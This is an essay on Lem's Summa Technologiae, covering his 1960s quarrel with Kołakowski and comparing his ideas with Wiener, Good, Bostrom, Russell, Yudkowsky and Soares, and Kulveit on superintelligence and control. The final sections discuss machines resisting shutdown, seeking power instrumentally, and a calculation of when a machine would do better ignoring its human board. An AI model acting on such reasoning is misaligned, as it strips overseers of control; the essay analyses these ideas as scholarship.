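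A defender of electrocracy could also say that people already live under regulators that nobody understands, and Lem supplies much of the evidence. He says that every society has kept itself in balance without knowing how, often through customs that look irrational to outsiders but make individuals behave more alike. The informal managers in his 1971 essay ran much of an economy that its official planners could no longer see. He mentions thalidomide, the sleeping pill that caused thousands of birth defects, to show that his story about the tooth medicine is not far-fetched, but companies and officials allowed that disaster without any black box. Wiener went further and counted armies, government bureaus and corporations as machines made of flesh and blood.

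The reply shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a machine. But human institutions usually contain people who can object. A ministry that wanted to put a drug in the water supply would need chemists to make it and engineers to add it, and any of them might refuse or tell a newspaper. If machines also ran the factory and the waterworks, nobody would be there to object. Voters can also dismiss a minister without losing the ministry, but if a country switched off Lem's regulator, there might be nobody else who knew how to do its work.

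These protections are unreliable, and a dictatorship can remove most of them without cybernetics. Lem also overlooks an advantage of machines, which is that engineers could record everything a regulator received and ordered, then run a copy on invented cases. Nobody can do this with a ministry. Lem says that his machine might act differently in the same situation, but enough trials would show how often it chose each course. His argument is therefore much stronger against a single regulator that nobody can replace than against several limited ones that people can test and switch off. Tests on a copy would probably reveal the plan for the drinking water, but they would miss the danger of the tooth medicine because the people who invented the test cases would not know about the mutations either.

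## The dispute among Polish philosophers, 1964–1965

The Warsaw philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed *Summa* in November 1964 in the literary monthly *Twórczość*, which Majewski calls the most important Polish literary journal of the time. His nine-page review, "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), filled the "Book of the Month" column. According to *Kołakowski i Lem* (Kolwas 2010), a Warsaw master's thesis on the quarrel that followed, Lem wanted professional philosophers to take up his questions. Lem was still angry about the review in 1991.

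Kołakowski had changed sides on science since his youth. He joined the communist party at 18, and in 1953 he argued that the logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz's theory of scientific language weakened trust in science and so helped the Church. The party later called him a "revisionist", and by the mid-1960s he was writing about religious dissenters. Kolwas points out that in opposing Lem, Kołakowski took much the same position he had attacked in his twenties. He was sceptical about the scientific picture of the world and defended knowledge that does not come from science.

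### The review

Kołakowski admits that he cannot judge the book properly, and he praises its intellectual qualities. He is irritated that Lem mixes so much solid information with so many fantastic ideas that the fantastic ideas come to seem as real as plans for a new bridge over the Vistula, and more real than new water filters for Warsaw. People in Poland, he says, had more modest technological dreams, such as a telephone that would connect Warsaw with the suburb of Pruszków, lifts that ran for weeks without a breakdown, glue that stuck and razor blades that shaved. He also makes fun of the title, saying that if Aquinas had treated theology as Lem treats technology, his *Summa* would have discussed how to add a fourth person to the Trinity and how to turn people into cherubs.

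Alongside the jokes, Kołakowski makes a more serious charge, that Lem is a "brilliant ideologist" of **scientistic technocracy**. By this he means the belief that every real human problem has a technological solution, even if people never find it. Someone who believes this need not like technology or want engineers to govern. Kołakowski grants that Lem hedges his predictions with "maybes" and "ifs" and does not worship progress, since the book is full of the dangers and conflicts that progress will bring.

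### Information and fairy tales

Kołakowski thought science fiction was useful because it shows people that seemingly permanent features of their world could be otherwise. But he thought a reader of *Summa* might have trouble telling a fairy tale from information. Mortimer Taube's complaint about the missing subjunctives, which Lem quotes, was much the same.

Lem does warn his readers at the start of the book and when he discusses the intelligence amplifier. But he is not always so careful. He says that the builders of living regulators are "halfway there", and he goes from an experiment on ciliates, which a laboratory could repeat, to chemical solutions that might do the work of a brain. A reader who knew little biology could easily lose track of where the information ended.

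The telephone joke makes a different and weaker point. A bad line to Pruszków is not evidence about whether an intelligence amplifier is possible, but it is a fair reminder that a country may know how to make something and still fail to make it. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, likewise says that Lem ignored political and economic circumstances when he published such an optimistic book in communist Poland. Yet Lem understood those circumstances well enough. In *Dialogues* he had explained how late reports and overloaded planners disrupt production, which partly explains why a country that could make good steel might still sell razor blades that did not shave.

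Kołakowski distrusted all forecasts. When the weekly *Przegląd Kulturalny* asked him what the world would be like in ten years, he sent an article that equated forecasting with fortune-telling. Kolwas answers him with a distinction from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Czeżowski, who divided things into the real and the merely imagined, and counted possible things as real. Kolwas says that Lem was writing about possible machines and that Kołakowski mistook them for imaginary ones.

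That only shifts the argument to which machines are possible. Lem can cite the human brain as evidence that nature allows a machine as capable as a person, but he has no such example for a machine a hundred times as capable. The intelligence amplifier might be possible in Czeżowski's sense, but Lem would need evidence to show this, not just a consistent description.

### Can technology solve every real problem?

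Whether Lem was a technocrat in Kołakowski's sense depends partly on what counts as technology. Lem defines it in his first chapter as the ways a community reaches its chosen goals, given its knowledge and how well it is organised. On this definition a vaccination campaign is a technology, and so perhaps is a law court. His maxim that only another technology can deal with technology is then nearly trivial, because almost anything a society did about a harmful machine would count as technology. If technology means only devices and drugs, the maxim is false, because the United States responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 with a law on the testing of medicines.

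Leś defends Lem by quoting his rejection of every form of government by machine. The quotation clears Lem of wanting to put machines in power, but it does not answer Kołakowski, because someone who believed every problem had a technological solution might still reject rule by machine as a bad solution.

Lem's reasons for the rejection are better evidence. One is that people want to choose their society's aims for themselves, and no device can determine what they ought to want. Death is also clearly a real problem, and in *Dialogues* Lem argues that copying people atom by atom would not solve it.

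Kołakowski's charge that Lem reduced people's metaphysical needs to physiology and cybernetics was better supported. In the later sections of his chapter on intellectronics, Lem treats faith as information that people cannot check against experience. It may be false and still do good. A patient who believes in a charm against warts may lose them, but the charm fails if the patient knows it is a sham. A mystical state can also mean a great deal to the mystic, though Lem holds that it conveys no information. He thinks drugs could produce both effects. He rates religion poorly as a way of regulating a society because it treats people one by one, easing each believer's pain but adding to the unhappiness of the whole.

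A widow who asks why her husband had to die might stop asking and feel better if a doctor gave her the right drug, but she would have no answer. Kołakowski later set out his view of such questions in *Obecność mitu* ("The Presence of Myth"), written in 1966 and published in Paris in 1972. He describes culture as having two trunks. Science grows from the technological trunk, which ultimately serves the survival of the species, and metaphysical questions grow from the mythical one. People meet these questions when physical pain, the death of someone close or the thought of their own death makes them notice that the world is indifferent to them. The questions are useless to technology, but he thinks people cannot avoid them.

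If Lem replied that a question without an answer is not a real problem, Kołakowski's definition would fit him trivially, because he would have excluded insoluble problems from the start. Lem also thought that thinking machines might produce metaphysical systems of their own, in which perfection in another world made up for the machines' defects in this one. They might need such beliefs to keep their inner balance. If so, greater intelligence would not remove the need for metaphysics, and Lem's own chapter contains a good argument for Kołakowski's side.

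Lem took the reduction further in "Biology and Values", an essay he wrote after *Summa* and added to *Dialogues*. He argues that if people understood a self-balancing system as well as they understand an electric doorbell, they would stop talking about its decisions and talk only about causes. Things have instrumental value for such a system if they help it keep its balance. This account works for a mouse and its food but works badly for a martyr, who dies for a belief. Lem can say only that some information acts on a system strongly enough to destroy it, and Majewski complains that he never explains where this information comes from. Lem concedes in the essay that the programme of turning culture into physics will probably remain utopian for ever.

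Lem sounded much less like a technocrat in a paper for a conference at the Polish Academy of Sciences in December 1966. If technology gave people whatever they wanted at once, he argued, nothing would keep its value, because value depends partly on how hard things are to get. People might end up with lives that were very easy but not worth living. According to Majewski, both essays went unnoticed. Lem said a few years later that he had never read anything on ethics.

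### Values and ruling machines

Kołakowski's best argument is that Lem's objection to religion as a regulator of society also applies to the black boxes that might govern one. Lem distrusts religion because experience cannot correct it, but experience cannot correct the axioms such a machine works from either. If a machine is ordered to keep living standards from falling, no measurement it makes can show that it should have had a different goal.

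Lem's reasons for keeping the machine out of power can't be tested either. He does not want every sixth child to grow a tail, or the whole population to become stupid, but no experiment could show that he is right not to want this. Kołakowski calls both the machine's axioms and Lem's objections **non-conditional values**, and says they are ultimately metaphysical. If untestable convictions harm society, as Lem says religious ones do, then these values must harm it too.

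Lem had already conceded part of this when he compared morality to geometry, with axioms that people could have chosen differently. He can answer the rest by separating beliefs from values. Anyone can test the belief that a procession will end a drought by comparing dry summers with and without processions. The view that nobody should secretly put contraceptives in the drinking water is a value judgement and contains no prediction to test. Lem can therefore keep his values and still reject testable beliefs when their holders protect them from the evidence. But he has to withdraw his general complaint that a conviction is a bad guide whenever experience cannot correct it.

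The argument holds however intelligent the machine is. Suppose a regulator a hundred times as intelligent as any economist correctly predicts that secret dosing would raise living standards by a tenth in thirty years. That does not settle whether the gain is worth the deception. An intelligence amplifier could find better means and foresee more of the consequences, but somebody would still have to choose its goals. Neither Majewski nor Kolwas reports that Kołakowski denied machines could surpass people, and his objection does not depend on denying it.

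### What is left for philosophy

Kołakowski also accused Lem of wanting to liquidate philosophy. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had asked what was left of philosophy after the results of modern science, and Kołakowski answered at the end of the review that everything was left. In his view, science explains the world while philosophy tries to understand it through values, and no result in one can remove a question from the other. He attributed the attempt to allow only explanation to the spite of the positivists. He called Lem a philosopher despite himself, because the dilemmas in his book called for value judgements.

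*Summa* gives the accusation some support. Lem's Designer drops every question that no experiment could settle, which would rule out much of metaphysics. But Lem asks philosophical questions throughout the book, such as whether it makes sense to call a scientific theory true. Kołakowski's division is also too sharp. Philosophers once argued over whether living things need a special vital force, and hardly anyone does now, because chemists and biologists explained what the force was supposed to explain.

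### The discussion in *Studia Filozoficzne*

In 1965 the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* published an editorial discussion of *Summa*. Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, and Leś both list it under issue 2. Bereś (2006), in *Ita dixit Lem*, describes a special issue numbered 2–3, in which Lem debated with the most eminent philosophers in Poland. Writing just after Lem's death, Bereś cites the discussion as proof of his enormous learning.

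Lem was more modest in the afterword he wrote for it. He said he was not a professional specialist in any of the disciplines the book covered. Leś compares the afterword to a student's thesis defence, in which Lem admits mistakes and simplifications but keeps to his main argument.

Leś names two of the participants, Helena Eilstein and Wacław Mejbaum. Lem valued Eilstein's comments, and she stayed interested in him. Okołowski's bibliography includes an article on Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* that she published under a pseudonym in two issues of a magazine in 1969. Mejbaum took a radical position on black boxes that astonished Lem, who described it as an almost frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics.

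Leś quotes Lem's reaction but not Mejbaum's reasons. Whether the reaction was fair depends on which kind of black box Mejbaum was attacking. A philosopher who rejected Ashby's method of looking for a rule that links inputs to outputs would be attacking cybernetics and much of medicine and psychology.

Lem's regulator for a society is different because nobody could find such a rule for it. A philosopher might think it reckless to build such a machine, or doubt that anyone could know it was working, without disagreeing with Ashby. Lem calls both simple devices and the regulator "black boxes", so he was partly to blame if Mejbaum's attack seemed to cover both.

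Mejbaum's objection challenges the central idea of intellectronics more directly than anything Kołakowski wrote about faith. If people need an explanation of how their machines work, they cannot have an intelligence amplifier until they have a theory of how it works.

Lem also replied to Kołakowski in the journal. He denied that he was an apologist for technology and said that he had too many reservations about the mighty forces people had set in motion. He was an ideologist of technocracy, he wrote, only in the sense that a person in a dinghy in the middle of the sea believes in oars, sail and mast. Such a person knows that without them the journey will end badly. He had called technology the only cure for technology because he thought it was true, and not from enthusiasm. (Majewski's note dates the passage to 1991, though he takes it from this discussion.)

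The dinghy analogy is a good answer to anyone who took Lem for an enthusiast, but Kołakowski had said that Lem was not one. It also leaves out Kołakowski's question, which was about how to choose the destination. A person alone in a dinghy wants to reach land and has no one to argue with about it. If a second person in the boat wants to reach a different coast, the oars and sail can't settle their disagreement.

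Leś thinks Lem was disappointed because he had wanted philosophers to develop his ideas, if only by arguing with them, and they corrected his terminology and methods instead. But Leś says that Lem used objections mainly as occasions to develop his own thoughts. Okołowski records that Lem still wrote for the journal himself from 1967.

### The chapter on art

Kołakowski successfully challenged Lem's claim that cybernetics was causing a crisis in literature because it could describe human behaviour more exactly than novelists did. He replied that in that case the crisis should have begun with Hippocrates, who already described people in medical terms. Few people would read a doctor's notes on a jealous husband instead of *Othello*, even if the notes were more exact.

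The first edition of *Summa* had a chapter on this subject, "Art and Technology", which Lem dropped from the expanded second edition of 1967. According to Kolwas, he dropped it because of a debate with Kołakowski in the German press, and he later told Bereś that he regretted it. If Kolwas is right, the debate must have taken place within about three years of the first edition. The review had already complained that Lem exaggerated the influence of cybernetics on culture, so it may have helped to persuade him.

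Majewski calls "Art and Technology" the original first chapter, while Kolwas says it was the last. Kolwas is probably right, because the current Polish edition opens with "Dilemmas", where Lem explains his subject and method, and it would have been odd to put a chapter on art before that.

### Virtual reality

The quarrel resumed over **phantomatics**, Lem's name in *Summa* for a technology that would give people artificial experiences they could not tell from real ones. In his 1964 review, Kołakowski had treated it as pure fiction. He doubted, among other things, that anyone would ever spend an erotic session with the young Greta Garbo without noticing that something was wrong. In 1989 he reprinted the review unchanged in his essay collection *Pochwała niekonsekwencji* ("In Praise of Inconsistency").

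By 1991 virtual reality was in the news, and Lem thought it proved him right. He said so in "Trzydzieści lat później" ("Thirty Years Later"), an article for the popular-science magazine *Wiedza i Życie*. About half of the article consists of excerpts from *Summa*. Lem wrote that technology had invaded the domain of philosophical doctrines, and he complained that a publisher had paid Howard Rheingold a large advance for a book on virtual reality. He directed most of his anger at Kołakowski, whom he accused of never bothering to learn about new technology and of believing in his own philosophical infallibility. He also made some fairly plain allusions to Kołakowski's communist past.

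Lem's evidence included a safety rule at a company called W-Industries, which did not let its employees drive for half an hour after a session in its driving simulation. Kolwas accepts this as sufficient proof that telling a simulation from reality is a real problem. The rule shows that a simulation can upset a driver's reflexes, but Lem needed evidence that a driver might not know whether the road was real. Sailors may sway on dry land after a long voyage even though they know they are ashore.

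Kołakowski replied in a letter to the magazine that he had never said the art of illusion could not progress, but that people would have to wait for a session with Garbo that felt authentic. He said he had thought his review contained more praise than criticism. He mocked Lem as a prophet who felt that mankind had overlooked him, and remarked that everyone is vain but the art lies in not showing it. Lem answered once more in February 1992. A few years later, Lem admitted that he had been too triumphant. He now said that virtual reality was to phantomatics as Nicolas Cugnot's steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769 was to a new Mercedes.

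In 1964 neither Lem nor Kołakowski had said when phantomatics should arrive or how good an illusion had to be to count, so Lem could treat the equipment of 1991 as a beginning and Kołakowski could treat it as a failure.

Kolwas also makes a philosophical case for Lem. Following the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, he quotes an essay in which Kołakowski says that the possibility of a deceiving demon is enough to call human knowledge into question, and that people would have to know there is a god to restore their confidence in it. Kolwas concludes that Kołakowski should have agreed that virtual reality affects the foundations of knowledge. The opposite seems to follow, because if the possibility of a demon is enough, philosophers already had the whole problem when Descartes described one in 1641, and a working machine adds nothing to it. The machine could still make the doubt more practical,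 since someone who owns one has an ordinary reason to wonder whether it is running.

None of this has much to do with machines more intelligent than people. Equipment can deceive its user without being intelligent, so even complete success with virtual reality would have left the intelligence amplifier as uncertain as before. The arguments about telephones, religion and the novel were equally unrelated to such machines. Of the arguments that Majewski, Kolwas and Leś report, only Kołakowski's about the values of a ruling machine and Mejbaum's attack on black boxes dealt with the subject directly.

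### Misunderstanding or different world views?

Majewski thinks the conflict rests on a misunderstanding. Kołakowski did not condemn *Summa* outright, but Lem saw only condemnation in the review. Majewski partly blames the book, which is as long as a scholarly treatise but as loosely argued as an essay, so readers can interpret it very differently. This explains the exchange of 1991 quite well. Lem set out to prove that phantomatics was possible, Kołakowski said he had never denied any progress in that direction, and they disagreed about whether the review had been friendly. Leś quotes the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who says Lem did not carefully read the positions he criticised.

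Kolwas thinks that careful reading would not have helped. Lem believed in a single natural world that science investigates, while Kołakowski believed that myth and religion concern something science cannot reach. Kołakowski wrote to Lem that the galaxies of their thinking were very far apart, and Kolwas agrees. Kolwas mostly takes Lem's side and attributes Kołakowski's hostility to his past. He thinks Kołakowski saw in Lem the scientific dogmatism that Kołakowski himself had once defended. That may explain why Kołakowski reacted so strongly, but his criticism could still be correct.

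Lem and Kołakowski's different world views explain their arguments about faith and about what science leaves to philosophy, and more patience would probably not have brought them to agree on either. Their world views explain the other disputes less well. Two people who disagree about God can still agree on what a headset must do to count as phantomatics. Kolwas himself finds the two men close on human nature, since both thought that evil was a permanent part of it and both defended Christian values. They were also closer on the question of machines that govern than either acknowledged. Lem wanted people to decide their society's aims, and Kołakowski's argument about non-conditional values gives a good reason why a machine could not derive those aims from the facts.

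In an interview that came out in 2008, two years after Lem's death, Kołakowski repeated what he had written about him in 1964.

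## Comparison with Western arguments about superintelligence and control

Lem's Polish critics said little about machines more intelligent than people, but English-language writers were beginning to discuss them, including Wiener and the British mathematician I. J. Good, who both wrote on the subject between 1960 and 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). **Superintelligence** means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Much of the later writing concerns the **control problem**, or how people can make sure a more capable machine does what they want.

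Many passages in *Summa* sound like these writers, but the resemblance is sometimes shallow. Two authors who both describe machines escaping from control are making the same argument only if they also give the same reasons.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He did so in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* in May 1960. He argued that people who believed this also assumed they could always step in and correct the machine. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM's computers. It used its earlier games to change the weight it gave to different features of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

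Wiener thinks people can probably work out every element of such a machine's behaviour sooner or later, though perhaps long after it has finished its task. The danger is that the machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, as when a car hits a wall before the driver has reacted. He compares people in this position to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because their limbs send back no information about where they are. Similarly, an off switch is no use to people who don't know when to press it.

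Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concludes that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

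Wiener also compares intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suspects that many Greek philosophers held as slaves ran the affairs of their less intelligent Roman masters. This comparison is weaker than the bottle factory example, because the philosopher had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and a machine may have none.

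Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel allowed that a machine might change those rules, or even design a better machine, but only after somebody had told it how.

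Samuel was right that his program had no will, and this answers the fear of a rebellion, which Wiener had encouraged by talking about slaves. But it does not address the problem of badly chosen purposes, because the bottle factory has no will either and still ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do.

Lem agreed with Samuel that machines would not rebel, but like Wiener he worried about the harm that an obedient one could do.

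Wiener returned to these questions in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on cybernetics and religion published the year he died. He warned that a machine built to seek goals will not necessarily seek its owners' goals. Its designers have to foresee the whole process, whereas people normally correct their plans as they go. He thought muddled goals had done limited damage in the past because people had limited means of achieving them. He criticized people who hoped that machines would save them the trouble of thinking. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he wrote that the future would be a struggle against the limits of human intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock". Lem, by contrast, hoped that machines would remove those limits, at least for science.

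### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had been a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the war. His paper on machine intelligence grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes. It opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) runs as follows:

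1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

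The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth does not, because it depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 150, and each later gain is half the one before. The next machines reach 175, 187.5 and 193.75, and none ever passes 200. If each gain is instead 1.5 times the last, ability grows without limit. Good had no way of knowing which case applied, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

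Good discusses control in only one clause, where he suggests asking the machine how to control it. He later became less hopeful. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in a 1998 autobiographical note, suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction".

### Four later arguments

Bostrom's case rests on two claims. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. The second is that most final goals give a machine reason to stay in existence, keep its goals unchanged, improve its intelligence and acquire resources, as means to those goals. The paperclip machine would have reason to seek power even if it did not value power for itself, because more power would let it make more paperclips.

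Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames the control problem on the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee when it is off. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because it can infer from their decision that it was about to do something they would dislike.

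Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a system's billions of internal numbers during training, but not how the finished numbers produce its behaviour. Training may also leave the system with preferences that nobody intended. Similarly, evolution gave people a liking for sweetness because sugar kept them alive, and they now satisfy it with calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with such accidental preferences to kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

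In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover. Economies and states have served people partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, firms and governments will need people less, and people will lose much of their influence. Any firm or state that holds back will be at a disadvantage against its competitors. As people lose influence in the economy, they will also find it harder to resist losing it in politics and culture.

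| Question | Lem | Wiener and Good | Later writers | Where the likeness lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does superhuman intelligence arise? | By trial, from parts nobody fully understands | Wiener: machines learn from experience. Good: people study the brain first | Yudkowsky and Soares: engineers grow it by training | Argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, theme with Good |
| Does it improve itself? | It learns, but designs no successor | Good: yes, again and again | Bostrom: yes, because this helps with most goals | Theme only |
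| Can people understand it? | No, and they need not | Wiener: yes, but perhaps too late | Yudkowsky and Soares: not at present | Argument |
| Where do its goals come from? | From axioms that its designers choose | Wiener: from the purpose people put in | Russell: it should learn them. Yudkowsky and Soares: by accident, from training | Argument with Wiener |
| How do people lose control? | By relying on advice they cannot check | Wiener: the machine is too fast. Good: it may not be docile | Bostrom: it takes power. Kulveit and colleagues: people cease to matter | Argument, in part, with Kulveit and colleagues |

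### Building without a design

Lem and Good both expected machines to surpass people in thinking, and neither saw any law of nature that ruled it out. They disagreed about how to begin. Good wrote that to design an ultraintelligent machine, "one needs to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he devoted much of his paper to a theory of how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings. Lem was willing to do without that knowledge, as long as the amplifier gave people "the only thing that is of importance to us: results".

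Lem is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares. His evidence that engineers can build "without any prior designs, calculations, or algorithms" is that human beings exist and nobody designed them. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison with evolution, and in both books the builder understands a process but not its product. But Lem put his hopes in ciliates and chemical solutions, whereas the systems Yudkowsky and Soares describe come from a written mathematical procedure run on ordinary computers. The perceptron is the only device in Lem's chapter that works this way, and he mentions it mainly as a step towards machines that could read.

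Lem recommends building without understanding because he sees no other way to get regulators complex enough for the job, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of understanding as a reason to stop building.

### The step Lem did not take

Lem's chapter on intellectronics does not describe machines designing more intelligent machines. He comes closest when he writes of "building ever greater 'intelligence amplifiers'", which would quickly leave scientists behind, but he does not say that the amplifiers would build one another. His regulators learn from their mistakes and extend their control "in the course of their own evolution", but even they do not aim to become more intelligent. In *Dialogues* he had written about systems that can produce others as complex as themselves, which is close to Good's argument, except that Good's machines design better ones. Lem did not write about machines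 that raise their own intelligence until his later work of fiction *Golem XIV*.

Lem's omission of Good's intelligence explosion is surprising because he had nearly all the parts of the argument. If his "gnostic machine" had produced a theory of how to build gnostic machines, the growth of science would no longer have depended on recruiting people, and Lem would have had an answer to his own information barrier.

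Bostrom gives a simple formula that shows how much this would matter:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty.

Suppose the difficulty of improving the machine stays constant. If people supply a steady effort, the machine's ability rises by the same amount each year, say from 100 to 110 to 120, and reaches 600 after fifty years. If the machine itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its ability, its ability grows by 10% a year, from 100 to 110 to 121. The difference is barely noticeable for some time, but after fifty years the machine's ability reaches about 11,700.

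Lem could have objected that the difficulty of designing better machines would not stay constant, since he did not expect exponential growth to last. Good did not address this objection in his five steps. But an intelligence explosion that eventually stopped might still stop far above the human level, and Lem guessed that humans are fairly ordinary among intelligent beings.

### Understanding that comes too late

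Lem comes closest to the other writers in his discussion of the black box. He writes of the machine that would rule an economy, "No one knows its algorithm—and no one can know it". Wiener makes the more modest claim that people may be able to understand a machine's behaviour in principle, but still not "within any given number of years or generations". Both conclude that the people in charge can't rely on inspecting the machine to predict what it will do.

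Wiener's version is easier to defend because it only has to show that an explanation may come too late to prevent damage, not that anything is unknowable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in much the same way that companies are making AI systems more capable much faster than anyone is learning to explain them, without claiming that researchers could never understand the inside of one.

Wiener attributes people's delay in understanding a machine mainly to its speed, and Lem to the number of things they would have to keep in mind at once. A slower machine would give Wiener's operator time to catch up, but it would not help Lem's minister, who could study the machine's equations for the rest of his life without grasping them. Lem's problem also arises with slow processes, such as a fall in the birth rate. Wiener comes close to this point at the end of his article, where he says that fifty years in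 the growth of science are like a day in a person's life, so a single scientist sees too little of the process to judge where it is going.

### Purposes and power

Wiener's bottle factory and Lem's steel mill both go wrong because each works toward its target without accounting for anything its owners forgot to include. A black box, Lem writes, "does not actually 'know' when exactly it is acting harmfully and toward whom". Lem acknowledges that the argument is Wiener's, and says that Wiener had such consequences in mind when he added a chapter on them to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. The chapter discusses much of the same material as the article in *Science*, including the stories of wishes that magic grants too literally.

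Lem also partly anticipates Bostrom's claim that any goal can accompany any level of intelligence. He holds that people deduce morality from axioms, and that the choice of axioms is "up to us". If so, a machine could not work out the right axioms through intelligence alone. But he never says what a very intelligent machine would do with the axioms it had. In his section on the beliefs of electric brains, he imagines machines with changeable goals, and calls this the cybernetic equivalent of free will. Bostrom, by contrast, expects a machine whose goal is to make paperclips to keep that goal, and to resist any change that would lead to fewer paperclips.

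Lem writes that regulators will not show "any signs of egoism or a desire for power", because only persons can have such things. Despite the apparent contradiction, Bostrom could accept this without weakening his own argument. The machines he describes seek power as a means to other goals, which does not require the kind of desire Lem rules out.

Lem even gives an example, his ruling machine. Intelligent people are hard to regulate, "which is why it will aim to reduce their number", though it is not hostile to them. But Lem never turns such cases into a general rule. His steel mill may destroy its rivals in order to survive, but it does so because its designers made survival its goal, whereas Bostrom claims that a mill with almost any other goal would also try to survive.

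Russell's remedy has no counterpart in Lem. When the human board in Lem's story uses its safety brake, the machine learns only that one route is closed. Russell would have it learn that people dislike the plan. Suppose the machine thinks that a measure has a 60% chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing them 10 units of harm. If it acts without asking, the average result is

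0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the machine asks a board that always knows whether a measure is good or harmful, the board allows only the good one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that cares about what people want therefore has a reason to preserve the board's power to stop it.

Lem's story about the tooth medicine shows where this fails, because the board's judgement there is little better than a guess. If the board in the example approved half of all measures at random, asking it would produce an average of only 1, and the machine would do more good by ignoring it. With these numbers, the board has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth asking. Russell and his colleagues accept a version of this point when they say that a self-driving car should not let a small child on the way to school switch it off. Lem's board, however, is made up of adult experts who know what they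 want but don't know what the medicine does.

### The coordinators

In "Doubts and Antinomies", the last section of the chapter, Lem describes how people lose control without anyone putting a machine in charge. This account draws little on the ruling machine he discusses earlier. Machines begin by managing production, the distribution of goods and the organisation of research in particular places. They come into conflict over investment and energy, so each country or continent needs a coordinator above them, and eventually there is one for the planet. People settle any remaining disputes.

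The disputes are too complicated for the human controllers to follow, so they use their own machines to repeat the coordinators' calculations. These machines may give different answers. Lem explains that a machine can be biased without having feelings, because two machines may weigh conflicting needs differently, much as two chess players will play different games against the same opponent. A controller who receives contradictory answers and can't judge either can only toss a coin. If the answers match, he carries the tape from one machine to the other and, in Lem's words, "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is".

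Lem considers a law against building any coordinator whose results a human controller cannot assess, but calls it "pure fiction" because a growing economy will eventually need more regulation than people can supply. He argues that a coordinator is worth building only if it handles more variables than a person can, and that a person then cannot check it. He overlooks answers that people can check but could not have found themselves. He is also too quick to call machines that contradict each other useless, since the controller can at least postpone the decisions on which they disagree.

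Dependence makes it hard to turn back. A modern city breaks down when the electricity fails, whereas a medieval one needed only food and water. Lem expects that people will keep the right to make the final decision, but that whenever they overrule the machine, its advice will prove to have been better. After several painful lessons, humanity might become "a well-behaved child", always ready to listen to good advice from No One. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells the Cyclops Polyphemus that he is called No One, so that when Odysseus blinds him, Polyphemus cries out that No One is hurting him. In Lem's version there really is nobody behind the advice, and the result is for people's own good.

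Kulveit and colleagues reach a very similar conclusion. In both accounts nobody seizes power, each step is sensible for the people who take it, and refusing becomes harder over time. The explanations overlap only partly. Lem emphasizes complexity, which would force even a single, peaceful world government to hand over its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues mostly emphasize competition and the fact that institutions no longer need people. Ending rivalry would therefore make the world much safer on their account but hardly any safer on Lem's.

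They also disagree about what people lose. Lem's coordinators make better decisions than people do, so people give up their authority but keep their comfort. Kulveit and colleagues see no reason for that comfort to last, since a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less incentive to look after them. Lem overlooks this, although the side effects of his own ruling machine should have suggested it.

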